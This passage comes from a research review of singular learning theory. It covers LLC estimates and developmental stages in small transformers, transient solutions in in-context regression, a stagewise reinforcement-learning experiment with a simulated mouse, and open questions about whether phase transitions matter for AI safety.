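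These results led the researchers to speak of "developmental stages" rather than phase transitions. In the toy model, training moved between isolated critical points and the loss had obvious plateaus, but in the transformers the loss kept falling and the gradients never came close to vanishing. The changes could also be slow. The fourth regression stage, for example, took almost 40% of training. The researchers had to estimate the LLC away from a minimum. A strong enough restraining term kept the estimates stable, but there is not yet a theoretical explanation of why they should be meaningful there.

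The LLC fell in three of the ten stages, which is the hardest result to reconcile with the original conjecture. The loss also fell in those stages, so the later solution was both more accurate and simpler. By the inequality above, a Bayesian learner would favour the later solution at every n, so it would never switch. Read strictly, these stages are counterexamples to the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, unless the smaller terms change this comparison or the stages are not moves between separate regions. Hoogland and colleagues suspect that the collapsing weights explain part of the fall in the LLC in the regression model, and describe a full theoretical account as an open problem.

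### Solutions that come and go

When a tradeoff changes over training, a solution should sometimes appear and later disappear. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) examined such a case in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, using transformers with 2.65 million parameters. The task was again in-context regression, but the hidden rules came from a fixed list.

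A network can do this task well either by learning ridge regression, a general method that works for any rule, or by in effect memorising the list and working out which rule is in use. Memorising gives lower loss on the training distribution but fails on new rules. With lists of intermediate length, the networks first approached the general method and then moved away from it, so their performance on new rules improved and later got worse.

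Carroll and colleagues explain this with the same tradeoff. The general method is simpler but less accurate, so it comes first, and the specialised one replaces it when accuracy matters more. Their LLC estimates for the two solutions support this. The tradeoff also explains the effect of the list's length. As the list grows, the general method gets closer to optimal, so there is less to gain from memorising and the switch should come later or not at all. Simplicity alone would explain why the general method appears, but not why it goes away. This is better evidence for the theory than a match between stages and structures, because there are two known solutions to compare.

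Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extended the theory to reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. Regret, the gap between the agent's expected reward and the best possible, replaces loss. They proved a version of the free energy formula for this setting and derived the same condition for a switch. The proof relies on an assumption that holds, for example, when the environment is deterministic and the model can represent an optimal policy.

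Their experiment used a simulated mouse looking for cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in a large share of episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. In a typical training run, the mouse first moved up or left at random. It then headed reliably for the corner, picking up the cheese if it was on the way. Finally, it went straight to the cheese wherever it was. Across 25 networks, the average LLC estimates in these three phases were about 28, 126 and 329.

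The LLC rose as the theory predicted, although Elliott and colleagues had chosen settings that made runs with two transitions as common as possible. With some other settings, the mouse skipped the middle phase. In every run, the LLC also drifted down late in the final phase, while the mouse's behaviour barely changed. As in the transformers, networks seem to keep simplifying after finding a good solution.

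Elliott and colleagues draw a lesson for alignment from the middle phase. If training had stopped there, the mouse would have pursued the corner, although its designers wanted it to pursue the cheese. In their view, a simple policy with the wrong goal can be the favoured solution for a given amount of data, and the right one may be a different algorithm. This differs from the usual view that such an agent only needs more training to refine what it has already learned. They acknowledge that the exact relation between their Bayesian learner and gradient descent is an open problem.

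### Are phase transitions the right focus?

All of these networks are tiny by current standards. In the interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Filan (2024) asked Murfet why the loss curves of large models look smooth if learning happens in phases. Murfet answered that structure can develop in stages with little visible effect on the loss, as it had in the 3-million-parameter model. But he said it was unclear whether the prediction was relevant to very large models, and that a year earlier his group had been sceptical even about toy models.

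Researchers have since applied the tools to models with a billion parameters or more, in work such as *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. Timaeus has also posted reinforcement learning runs on language models of about 410 million and 1 billion parameters. But showing that a large model develops in stages is harder than measuring it.

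*A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) provides some independent evidence of abrupt change at this scale. It reports that two measures of how a 1.4-billion-parameter model processes text jumped together between training steps 256 and 512. The paper uses a different notion of phase, so it does not test the Bayesian account. The researchers had only 19 saved copies of the model from the whole of training, so the change could have been spread over a couple of hundred steps.

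Kosoy objected that generalisation should be the central focus rather than phase transitions, and this objection applies even if large models do turn out to have stages. Murfet's preference for studying emerging structure first seems sensible given what was tractable in 2023. But Kosoy's point is about what would matter most if it worked, and the falling LLC and the slow stages have since made a narrow focus on phase transitions harder to defend.

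A related worry is that the behaviours most relevant to safety may develop through many small changes across the whole network. Hoogland and colleagues expect only large-scale changes, such as the arrival of in-context learning, to show up in the LLC of a whole model. Measuring single components should reveal smaller changes, but researchers need some idea of which components to measure.

Whether researchers can anticipate a transition also matters for safety. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) uses the theory to show that a training example's influence on the model should peak at phase transitions, which gives researchers another signal to watch. But as *Understanding AI from the Inside* reported in November 2026, most of the LLC evidence comes from matching transitions to known events after training, and nobody has yet shown that the method can predict a transition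 in advance.
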